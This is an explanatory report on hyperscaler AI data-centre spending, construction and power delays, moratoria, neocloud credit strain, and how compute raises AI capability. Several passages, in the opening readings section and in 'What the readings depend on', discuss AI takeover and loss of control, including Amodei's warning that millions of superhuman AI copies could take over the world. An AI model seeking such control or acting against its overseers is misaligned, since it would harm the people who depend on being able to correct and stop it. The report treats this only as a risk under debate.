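# AI data-centre spending, the arrival of transformative AI, and the risk of runaway systems

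## What is being built, and the opposing readings of it

AI data centres are large buildings that house specialised chips and the networking, cooling and power equipment the chips need. Companies use them to develop AI models and to run those models for customers. Five American firms, Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, pay for most of the current construction. Together they are on course to spend around $800 billion in 2026, about five times what they spent in 2022. Some observers expect this spending to bring great scientific and economic benefits sooner, others expect it to bring AI systems that nobody can control sooner, and others expect it to change little.

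Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a firm spends on assets that last for years, rather than on running costs such as wages and electricity. For AI data centres, it goes mainly on chips, buildings and power equipment. The few firms that run the largest cloud data centres are called hyperscalers. Fitzgerald (2026) quotes Alphabet's own breakdown for the third quarter of 2026 in *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally on his blog. About 65% of Alphabet's technical investment went on servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of six years, and the rest went on data centres, which last between seven and forty years. Alphabet therefore expects the servers and networking equipment to be worn out or outgrown by the early 2030s.

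The firms are ultimately buying compute, or computing power, which engineers often count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute makes a model. Experimental compute tests research ideas, many of which fail. Inference compute runs the finished model to produce answers, and is a continuing cost. The research firm Gartner names fast-growing inference demand as one cause of the rise in spending, according to Business Standard's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027*. A capex figure does not determine how compute is split among these uses, and chips used only to answer customers' questions do little directly to improve the next model.

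Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, so the term describes ability rather than effect. Definitions of AGI vary a good deal, and a predicted date means little without the definition behind it. A timeline is a prediction of when a stated level of AI will arrive. A time horizon is a measurement of existing models. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. For example, a model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person four hours. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes.

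### The size of the spending

The economics working paper *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles the five firms' capex from regulatory filings and management forecasts. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total | Total as share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 | 0.6% |
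| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 | – |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 | 3.4% |

Their benchmark is the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when investment peaked at about 1.5% of US GDP. Spending on AI infrastructure was just under that level in 2025 and is forecast to exceed it by a wide margin in 2026. The margin is probably narrower than it looks, because the percentages divide the firms' worldwide spending by US GDP alone. The total also includes spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, offices and older cloud services. Subtracting the entire $155 billion spent in 2022 as ordinary business leaves about 1.9% of GDP for 2026, and if a fifth of that goes abroad, the two booms are about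 the same size. The telecom figure presumably includes some ordinary business too, so it seems safe to describe the AI boom as at least as large.

The jump from 2025 to 2026 also needs correcting. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May. The table uses those financial years through 2025 and then switches to roughly calendar years, so it omits about $70 billion that the two firms spent in the second half of 2025. The quarterly figures and growth rates that Wachter and Wachter also print give a total of about $410 billion for calendar 2025. The rise into 2026 is then a little over 80% rather than the paper's 98%, which is still extraordinary growth for firms of this size.

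Companies also differ in what they count as capex. Microsoft and Meta include some lease payments that Amazon and Alphabet leave out. Oracle excludes chips that its customers prepay for or bring themselves, and Wachter and Wachter estimate that at the peak of construction Oracle's data centres could hold 1.3 to 2 times as much computing hardware as its capex suggests. Totals also depend on which companies are included. Including xAI and four smaller data-centre owners would add $38 billion to the 2025 total. The research firm TrendForce forecasts a 2026 total of $957 billion when four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) are included, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Gartner counts all AI infrastructure, whoever buys it, and arrives at $1.56 trillion for the same year, as Business Standard reports.

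The forecasts in the 2026 row date from the first months of the year, and the firms have since reported three quarters of actual spending. Amazon now expects to spend about $220 billion, according to *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* gives Alphabet's range as $195–205 billion. Meta has raised the bottom of its range, which is now $135–145 billion, according to Portfolio.hu's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026). Microsoft cut its forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Fitzgerald puts the total for the four firms at $720–740 billion. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so a fourth quarter as large as the third, at $210 billion, would bring the total within that range.

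Oracle's spending is harder to estimate. It spent $28.5 billion between June and August, including about $18 billion of its own net cash, Sophia reports in *Oracle's quarterly revenue beats estimates as AI boom drives cloud demand*. It plans to spend $70 billion in the year to May 2027, plus $20–25 billion in prepayments for components, according to Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Soars 7% After-Hours*. Wachter and Wachter's figure of $65 billion for Oracle in 2026 now looks low if the prepayments count. Keeping that figure puts the five firms' total at $785–805 billion. The rating agency Moody's expects the same five and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that specialises in AI, to spend more than $800 billion, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*.

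The estimates for 2027 are less firm. Amazon has told investors to expect "meaningfully more" and Alphabet has said its capex will "increase significantly", but neither has given a dollar figure. Wachter and Wachter based their $1,090 billion estimate on signed leases, customer contracts and recent growth. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest firms alone will probably spend a trillion dollars, and Moody's thinks its group of six could spend more than that. These three estimates rely on largely the same company disclosures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be.

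### Three readings of the same money

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gives the hopeful reading. In the company's third-quarter results (Meta, 2026), he says "our investments are paying off" and describes progress "toward delivering personal superintelligence for everyone", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. Andy Jassy of Amazon calls the present moment "a once in a lifetime opportunity", but he is describing a cloud business with a trillion dollars of revenue within five to ten years. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon and Alphabet, the two biggest spenders, did not mention superintelligence when they presented their results last quarter. They justify the construction by customers' demand for computing, which a firm can believe in without thinking that anything like a second industrial revolution is close.

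Live Trading News' *AI Is Not Overvalued. It Is Underestimated*, an unsigned article on a trading site, presents a bolder version of this view. It is poor evidence for the view, but it states the causal claim plainly: "Compute is the scarce input. Models are the tools that convert it into capability." It concludes from this that places which block data centres will later pay more to buy the same capability from someone else.

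The best-known statement of that claim is *Situational Awareness*, an essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *Situational Awareness* extrapolated from the growth of compute and the improvement of methods to AGI by around 2027, and suggested that total investment in AI could pass $1 trillion a year by then. The investment forecast now looks close to right. That does not confirm the date for AGI, which also depended on assumptions about how much ability the money would buy.

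Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the alarmed reading in his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports on. He expects that by about 2027 clusters, the groups of linked chips that train and run models, will be big enough to run millions of copies of an AI at once, each working at superhuman speed. He compares these copies to a country of geniuses and writes that, if it chose to, such a country "would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world". It might act for itself or for a person with the same ambition. He thinks AI this powerful could exist within one to two years of the essay, but he rejects the idea that catastrophe is inevitable.

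Amodei is also among the most hopeful people in the industry. Wachter and Wachter cite his essays of 2024 and 2026 as the extreme case of optimism about growth, with AI compressing decades of scientific progress into years and the industry spending "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". His company has committed to securing up to five gigawatts of Amazon's AI chips. His hopes are consistent with his fears, because a data centre that can do a century's research in a decade could do great good if its systems do what people want and great harm if they don't, and the potential for both grows with its size.

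The most definite sceptical figure comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Wachter and Wachter report his 2024 estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. In an economy of about $31.5 trillion, that is about $220 billion a year of extra output after ten years. The five firms are spending more than three times as much in 2026 alone. The comparison is rough, because the firms sell to the whole world and can profit by taking business from others without making anyone more productive. Still, if Acemoglu is right, it is hard to see how investment on this scale could pay for itself. He bases his estimate on the tasks that AI can take over, so it depends on a judgement about what future systems will be able to do, which the other two camps dispute.

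Investors have a narrower complaint, that capex is using up cash. By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow of the four largest spenders, the cash left after running costs and capex, has fallen by 70% in a year to $62 billion. "Operations generated plenty of cash but their capex just absolutely swallowed it," the portfolio manager Dave Wagner says of Amazon in *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years*. Fitzgerald mockingly proposes the caption "$2 trillion in CAPEX for this?" Key4biz, reporting on the Moody's analysis, writes that the most visible economic effects in 2027 should come from the building work itself, and that a general rise in productivity has yet to appear.

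These complaints concern whether shareholders will get their money back, not whether AI will transform anything. According to Live Trading News, Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, has conceded that there is some irrationality in the investment cycle and compared it to the early internet, where investors put in too much money but the technology still turned out to be profound. A sceptic who argues that the spending is a misallocation and also that it changes little needs a second claim, about the limits of the technology, because a falling cash balance is not evidence of those limits. Acemoglu makes such a claim.

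### What the readings depend on

People who are hopeful about AI and people who are alarmed by it both assume that more compute will bring transformative AI sooner. If that is false, the data centres will hasten neither the cures that the first group expects nor the takeover that the second fears. The two groups disagree about what happens after transformative AI arrives, especially about whether people will be able to direct the systems they have made, and capital spending figures are not evidence either way on that question.

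The premise combines several claims, and each could fail while the others hold. The money has to turn into working compute, which also takes chips, buildings and electricity, and some projects are already late. The compute then has to make AI more capable. It could do so by allowing larger training runs that produce a better model, by letting researchers try more ideas, or by letting a developer run more copies. Amodei's "country of geniuses" relies on the last of these, but more copies of a mediocre model would not be alarming.

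Forecasters then have to get from measured capability to a date for transformative AI. A model that improves steadily on tests may still be far from doing most of the economy's work, so they have to estimate how far, and how much of that gap compute will close. Linking compute to danger requires a separate argument, because a very capable system could remain perfectly obedient. Anyone who expects loss of control has to explain why such a system would act against the wishes of the people running it, and why they could not then stop it.

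## From planned spending to working data centres

Turning a budget for AI data centres into computing power takes several steps, and the slowest are not the most expensive. A firm approves the money, orders chips, finds a site, obtains permits and applies for an electricity connection. Builders then put up the halls and fit the power and cooling equipment. Technicians install the chips and test them until thousands work together reliably. The firm cannot use or sell the computing power it has paid for until those tests succeed.

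The chips cost the most but arrive fairly quickly. Epoch AI estimates that an order of tens of thousands takes around half a year. Sites take longer. Projects that broke ground in the year to the third quarter of 2026 did so an average of just over two years after they were announced, up from about 18 months in the first half of the decade, according to GlobalData figures in IT-Online's *ESG, infrastructure constraints put AI progress at risk* (2026). The real wait is probably longer, because that average leaves out projects that have yet to break ground, and most announced projects are still being planned. Construction then typically takes another 18 to 24 months, according to David Goldman's CNN article *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built* (2026).

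Electricity can take the longest. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Capital alone no longer clears a site* that Morgan Stanley estimates waits for a grid connection are already five to seven years in some American regions. In Europe's main data-centre hubs, the wait can reach seven to ten years. Firms carry out as many steps as they can at the same time, so a data centre's opening date depends on whichever step finishes last.

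### What ten billion dollars buys

*Tracking Trillions*, an analysis for Goldman Sachs by Lee and Greenbaum (2026), lists the prices needed to convert dollars into compute. Its standard chip is Nvidia's Rubin GPU (a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI work). Each costs $80,500, including its share of the surrounding server, and draws 3,000 watts. Cooling and electrical losses multiply this by 1.2, so the site draws 3,600 watts per chip. A data centre costs $15 million per megawatt (MW), and new power supply costs $2,500 per kilowatt.

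Lee and Greenbaum do not say whether the $15 million applies to all the power the site draws or only to the power that reaches the chips. The table shows the results for both cases.

| Per GPU | $15M per MW of site power | $15M per MW reaching the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and share of server | $80,500 | $80,500 |
| Building | $54,000 | $45,000 |
| Power supply | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Total | $143,500 | $134,500 |
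| **For $10 billion** | | |
| Number of GPUs | 69,700 | 74,300 |
| Site power | 251 MW | 268 MW |

So $10 billion buys about 70,000 chips drawing about 250 MW, and the ambiguity changes the answer by less than 7%. The building price matters more. Lee and Greenbaum vary it from $11 million to $19 million per megawatt, which on the first reading gives from 77,000 chips down to 63,000. They note that market commentary increasingly puts the newest designs at $15–20 million, so their central figure is at the low end of that range. However, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that construction costs per megawatt fell in late 2025 for the first time in the current boom, according to T&D World's *U.S. Data Center Development Faces New Challenges Amid Slowing Growth* (2026).

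A cloud company's plans provide a rough check on Goldman Sachs's prices. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the chief executive of Nebius expects five gigawatts (GW, each 1,000 MW) to cost roughly $250 billion, or about $50 billion per gigawatt. Goldman Sachs's prices work out to $40 billion per gigawatt of site power, or $48 billion per gigawatt reaching the chips.

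The computation a set of chips can perform in a training run depends on each chip's speed and the share of that speed the run achieves. Epoch AI puts the H100, an Nvidia chip two generations older than Rubin, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and assumes that a training run achieves about 30% of that. At that rate, 70,000 H100s would perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in two months. The same number of Rubin chips would perform considerably more in the same time. For comparison, Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a prominent Chinese model from late 2024, took on the order of 10²⁴ FLOP.

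The roughly $800 billion that the five largest American spenders will invest in 2026 would pay for about 20 GW at Goldman Sachs's prices. But S&P Global projects only about 8 GW of net new capacity in the US and Canada in 2026 and about 20 GW in 2027, according to Mint (2026). Some of the remaining capacity is outside the US and Canada, and some of the money replaces old machines or has nothing to do with AI. The rest of the money presumably pays for data halls that will open in 2027 or later, so a year's capex is a poor guide to the compute that comes online that year.

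### Why larger projects take longer

Epoch AI argues that compute will grow more slowly even if investors have plenty of money. Nobody knows how much a company would earn from a thousand times more compute, and buying it would cost at least a thousand times as much. Investors will therefore expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check what each stage earned before paying for the next. They cannot check until the data centre is open and the new model is on sale. Larger stages take longer to build, so the wait grows with each stage. Epoch's estimates are as follows.

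| One company's investment in compute | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

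Lead times grow by about one year for every tenfold increase in investment. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

Longer lead times explain only part of that five-year delay. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold steps, so at one extra year per step, the last project would need less than two years more than the first. The rest of the delay comes from adding up the waits at every stage in between, which is only valid if investors hold back until they see results. Epoch also thinks the effect could plausibly be half as large, although that estimate starts from eight months per tenfold step rather than a year. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data centre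 in 122 days, so a determined owner can greatly shorten the usual schedule. Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 GW, is scheduled to take four to five years.

Colossus needed about 300 MW and was, as far as Epoch knew, the largest AI supercomputer at the time. Sites of that size are becoming ordinary. The International Energy Agency (IEA) uses satellite images to track 93 large AI sites that firms are building or expanding. Their combined capacity rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and should reach 50 GW on completion, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). That is an average of about 180 MW per site now and 540 MW when finished. At Goldman Sachs's prices, the average finished site would cost about $21 billion, well within Epoch's range for very large projects.

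Some evidence suggests that size slows projects down. Wood Mackenzie found in a survey that in the first quarter of 2026, 53% of American projects had passed the permitting stage but made up only 32% of planned capacity, so the larger projects were evidently further behind (Data Centre & Network News, *US data centre pipeline growth slows in Q1*, 2026). Morgan Stanley's analysts also think that local opposition rises faster than a project's size.

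However, the growth of compute has not slowed yet. The IEA's eightfold rise in two years is faster than Epoch's baseline of 2.2-fold a year, though the IEA was describing a selection of fast-growing sites and Epoch a single company. Companies are also committing money long before they can know what their data centres will earn, whereas the investors in Epoch's argument wait to see returns. Six companies have signed data-centre leases worth more than $1.2 trillion in total, according to a Moody's count cited in Lichtenberg's article. Epoch's argument will apply more strongly if lenders start to insist on seeing returns first. Even then, a company could enlarge its training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving them more of the compute it already has, so any effect on forecasts of transformative AI would be delayed.

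### Announced, financed, under construction, operating

Announcements are a poor measure of what firms will build. CNN found 3,969 planned American data centres but only 802 under construction. Goldman Sachs analysts explained the gap by pointing out that developers often apply in several regions at once and then choose the best site. Texas alone has received requests to connect more than 474 GW to the grid, about 90% of it for data centres. The IEA puts the current capacity of all the world's data centres at about 120 GW.

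Analysts who discount the announcements arrive at similar fractions, between 32% and 40%, though their totals differ considerably. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) counts 300 GW announced in the US for 2027–2030 and forecasts that 121 GW will open. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a property economist at Columbia University, expects developers to build 180 of 565 GW over the next decade. The investment firm Bernstein considers about 35% of the American pipeline credible, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* (2026).

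The research firm SemiAnalysis has audited individual sites for projects nearer completion, and expects 38 GW of American capacity to open in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). Buildings are under construction for 22 GW of this. The other 16 GW is mostly financed and has reached site work. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) uses thousands of satellite images and covers projects with any completion date.

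| Stage (US) | Capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Announced for 2027–2030 | 300 GW | Rystad Energy |
| Likely to open in 2027–2030 | 121 GW | Rystad Energy |
| Due in 2027, mostly financed, with site work under way | 16 GW | SemiAnalysis, in Tom's Hardware |
| Due in 2027, with buildings going up | 22 GW | SemiAnalysis, in Tom's Hardware |
| Under construction, any completion date | 58 GW | Cleanview |
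| Operating | 65 GW | Cleanview |

These rows overlap, so they cannot be summed. The 58 GW figure is the most useful for the next two years because it is based on visible construction, though it includes halls that will open late.

Developers began 38 GW of this work in the past twelve months, twice as much as in the previous twelve. New starts fell from a record 11.7 GW in the second quarter to 8.4 GW in the third, then picked up, with 4.6 GW started in October alone. Cleanview thinks it is too early to call the dip a trend.

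Forecasters disagree about how much data-centre capacity will open in 2027. SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW in the US, almost twice what S&P Global expects for the US and Canada together. Morgan Stanley forecasts 32 GW for the hyperscalers and the smaller AI cloud firms, according to Freedom Bunker's *People, Power And Politics* (2026). SemiAnalysis and S&P Global both expect additions to more than double from 2026.

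### What held projects back in 2026

Electricity has been the most persistent obstacle. In the territory of PJM, the grid operator for the Mid-Atlantic states, utilities have committed to supply 78 GW of data-centre demand, but only 36 GW of generating capacity is on its way, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Breaking the speed limit* (2026). New long-distance transmission lines are five to ten years off. In Texas, the problem is instead that power sells for $30–40 per megawatt-hour, while investors need $78–100 for a new gas plant to be profitable.

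Many developers therefore plan to build their own gas plants. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) attributes this to grid delays and the large rewards for opening early. Wood Mackenzie counts more than 90 GW of such plants in American connection queues but expects many never to be built, because only the richest and most experienced firms can manage them. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026) reports that the bank estimates an American power gap of 32 GW in 2028, about 34% of what developers say they will need, even after allowing for gas turbines, fuel cells and nuclear sites.

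Equipment was also in short supply. The wait for the transformers that connect a power plant to the grid has tripled, according to JPMorgan figures cited by CNN's Goldman, and bookings at GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, have doubled to $200 billion. TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* reports that the research firm Omdia found memory costs had risen roughly fivefold and storage costs threefold since early 2025. More expensive memory does not necessarily delay a project, but the same budget then buys fewer working machines.

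Delays were already common, with about 72% of scheduled capacity opening on time, but Goldman Sachs now expects only about half of the AI capacity due by 2028 to do so. The consultancy Sightline Climate tracked projects around the world and found that 26% of the 110 large ones due in 2025 ran late. It expected 30–50% of the 140 due in 2026 to be late too, according to Latitude Media (2026). One reason was that up to 11 GW of the 16 GW due in 2026 had shown no sign of construction by February, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The analytics firm SynMax used satellite images to judge that almost 40% of American projects were at risk of running late, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. The late share seems to have risen from a little over a quarter to between a third and a half. These figures are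 mostly forecasts of delays, and headlines such as TechRadar's, which used the phrase "canceled or delayed", make them sound much worse.

The Financial Times reported in October that at least 47 large American projects had been delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026. The count comes from RegLayer, a regulatory data company, which considers the figure conservative because it covers only the largest projects. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. The second count is higher despite covering a shorter period, presumably because it includes smaller projects. Neither count distinguishes a delay of a few months from a cancellation, so neither can be used to estimate lost compute.

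Morgan Stanley's widely repeated figure, that 35–50% of planned AI capacity faces delays or opposition, has the weakest support. Mint (2026) attributes it to the bank but gives no report, date or region. The range is close to Sightline's, and it could cover anything from objections at a public meeting to a cancelled project. When Morgan Stanley's analysts estimated delays alone in November, they expected about 5 GW to move from 2028 to 2029.

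### Local moratoria and the midterm elections

A moratorium is a temporary legal pause, usually on new applications. Wood Mackenzie counted more than 400 state and local moratorium actions from January 2026 to mid-November, compared with 45 in the previous three years. Asianet Newsable's *The AI Buildout Has A New Problem, And It’s Not Nvidia* (2026) describes a note in which Stephanie Aliaga of JPMorgan Asset Management cites the count. Many of these actions affect no project. Michigan, for example, has 45 moratoria in force, but they affect almost no planned capacity. Mint mistakenly reports the count as action against 400 data centres.

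SemiAnalysis compared each moratorium with nearby projects. About 21 GW of planned capacity lies in areas with a pause, but only three projects, totalling about 2.3 GW, are likely to open later as a result. A pause does not revoke existing permits, and a short one may end before a developer needs the next approval. Some sites are exempt on a technicality. For example, the city of Brownsville in Texas removed the land for a planned SpaceX data centre from its city limits, so its moratorium does not apply there. The 2.3 GW excludes the effect of Texas's pause on state permits, which could have been far more important.

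State governments can stop more than towns can. In July, New York imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres of 50 MW or more, the first of its kind, according to CNA's *Where authorities are restricting data centres amid AI boom* (2026). Aliaga notes that sixteen states considered moratorium bills and only one legislature passed one. That was evidently Maine's, and the governor vetoed it. In Texas, the environmental regulator stopped issuing data-centre permits in September and resumed on 17 November. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, has approved no large new connections since August and has until 10 December to deliver an audit of the projects in its queue.

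On 3 November, voters in ten states rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to The Straits Times' *The great data centre slowdown has begun*. Democrats who had promised to pause or restrain construction won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. By the next morning, senior leaders at OpenAI were discussing whether to lower their expectations of data-centre capacity for 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*.

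The elections will probably affect construction less than the votes suggest. Democratic governors will soon lead states with 77% of the capacity planned for 2027–2030, but Rystad Energy says most of the winners campaigned on making data centres pay for their grid costs rather than on stopping them. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has promised a new pause from 19 January, which Rystad estimates would delay about 3 GW if it lasted until September 2027. If such pauses went on for another year, they would delay more than 10 GW and leave the US with about 170 GW at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW. By comparison, ordinary construction delays already push nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects for 2027–28 past its planned year.

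New rules on grid connections may last longer than any of the pauses. From January, Virginia will require large customers to commit to 14 years of service and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. For the $10 billion data centre in the worked example, the collateral would be up to $375 million before the site drew any power. A hyperscaler can afford this, but a developer who hopes to find a tenant later may not be able to. Aliaga expects such requirements to eliminate speculative projects and help the well-funded ones. She considers construction from 2028 onward the most exposed, because those projects still need permits, power and loans.

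### The tightening of credit

The smaller AI cloud firms, known as neoclouds, cannot pay for construction with income from an older business. They have to raise money repeatedly, mostly as debt, as a Barron's analysis in Mint explains. If lenders refuse at any point, building stops, even if demand for compute is strong.

In the autumn of 2026 many lenders did refuse. Worldwide sales of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh's summary of press reports. Two months are weak evidence of a trend, since one very large deal can swell a month's total, but borrowers also reported difficulty raising money. In late October the head of Nebius, which had raised perhaps a fifth of the $250 billion it needs for its five gigawatts of capacity, described some sources of capital as "temporarily closed".

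CoreWeave, one of the biggest neoclouds, shows why lenders worry. It runs 51 data centres and has $72 billion in liabilities. It leases its buildings for 15 years or more but rents the computers inside to customers such as Meta and OpenAI for shorter periods, so it could still owe rent after its customers have left. Its shares lost almost a quarter of their value in one week of October, and the yield on one of its bonds rose above 15%. In November, debt it had issued in September was trading at 67 cents on the dollar. CoreWeave's chief executive calls the market's reaction irrational.

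Construction delays and credit problems can worsen each other. Many leases allow the customer to cancel if the data centre opens late, and lenders have little reason to finance a building that may lose its tenant. Anthropic can cancel a $45 billion agreement with the neocloud Nscale if a large project in West Virginia is delayed. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August, compared with nearly 500,000 planned. Cleanview found that construction of a 720 MW building for Anthropic on Nscale's West Virginia campus began in October.

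Lee and Greenbaum had described this danger in May. In their milder case, bottlenecks spread the same total investment over more years. In the severe case, enough projects stall at once that investors begin to doubt whether the revenue will ever arrive, and cut their plans. They judged that the industry was closer to the milder case, with little margin. By November, the neoclouds looked closer to the severe case.

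If neoclouds fail, the effect on the supply of compute depends on which ones. Industry executives expect today's hundreds of neoclouds to shrink to between seven and ten, according to reporting by The Information cited in SBS's *미국 데이터센터 47건 차질…"AI 인프라 붐 균열*. If a firm that leases its data halls failed, such as CoreWeave, another tenant could take over the finished building. Construction would suffer more if a firm that builds its own failed, such as Nebius or Nscale.

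Hyperscalers are less exposed because advertising, software and older cloud services bring in money whatever happens to AI. Oracle is the weakest of the five. After regulators blocked a gas pipeline to the site of its Project Jupiter in New Mexico, Oracle warned that events beyond its control could delay or end the project, according to The Week's *Data centers*. Oracle said in June that it would issue no more debt in 2026, but it sold $10 billion of bonds and $10 billion of shares in the week of the elections.

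Even the richest firms are raising money. According to Barron's, Microsoft was the only big AI spender that still had positive free cash flow in the September quarter. This implies that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had negative free cash flow, though the article gives no figures for them. Fitzgerald's $62 billion total for the four firms presumably covers a full year. Negative free cash flow does not mean that Alphabet is losing money, but it has to cover the gap from savings or investors, and it has raised capital since August. Microsoft sold $25 billion of debt the day after it reported its results, its first such sale since 2017. In Barron's view, none of these companies risks being shut out of the market, but they are acting as if time were short.

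On 21 November Musk warned that the industry would run short of cash in 2027. He wrote that even a few months' delay between paying for compute and getting it to work reliably would require "hundreds of billions of incremental dollars just for working capital", meaning money to cover bills until revenue arrives. He published no calculation. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns Data Centre Delays Could Leave AI Firms Short* (2026) points out that he has a commercial interest through SpaceX, which owns xAI.

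His figure is about right for the value of idle equipment. If firms spend $1 trillion in 2027 and everything starts work three months late, about $250 billion worth of equipment will be idle at any time. The firms would need less extra cash than that, because they would only have to replace the missed revenue. Equipment that earns back its price in four years would bring in $250 billion a year per trillion dollars spent, so a three-month delay would cost a little over $60 billion. The shortfall would reach hundreds of billions only if the delays were much longer or customers cancelled. Hyperscalers could probably borrow $60 billion between them, but a neocloud whose lenders have already stopped responding could fail because it lacked a very small fraction of that amount.

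## How extra computing power makes AI more capable

A developer with more working chips can use them to improve its AI in four ways. It can train a larger model on more text, give a model more practice at solving problems, run more experiments to find better training methods, or let the finished model compute for longer before it answers. All four use the same chips, but their returns differ.

Training starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Post-training then turns this predictor into something useful. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the part of post-training that has grown most. In RL, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. RL has produced reasoning models, which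 write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Each step takes computation, so longer reasoning uses more inference compute per question.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's error to the resources its developer put in. The best known comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues on a model called Chinchilla. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give its form, which in the usual notation is:

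L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Researchers estimate the other letters from the training runs. E is the error that would remain however large the model, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow, but more and more slowly. A developer that enlarges only the model soon gains little, because the data term does not shrink.

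Training a model takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on roughly two trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should enlarge the model and the text in equal proportion, so a developer with a hundred times more compute should use a model ten times larger and ten times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended too little text, based on an earlier scaling law.

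When model size and training data are increased in the best proportion, each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed fraction of the reducible loss, which is the loss above the floor E. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the scaling exponents that different teams have measured. Its own result implies a reduction of about 19% per tenfold increase, and Hoffmann's implies 30%. The returns are predictable, but each further reduction of the same proportion takes ten times as much compute as the last.

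The Chinchilla formula is now mostly of historical interest. It covers only pre-training and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers now train them on far more text than the formula recommends. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates that they use up to a hundred times as much.

### Effective compute

Better methods let the same chips produce a more capable model. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by the gains from algorithmic progress. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a developer that adopts it doubles its effective compute without buying more chips.

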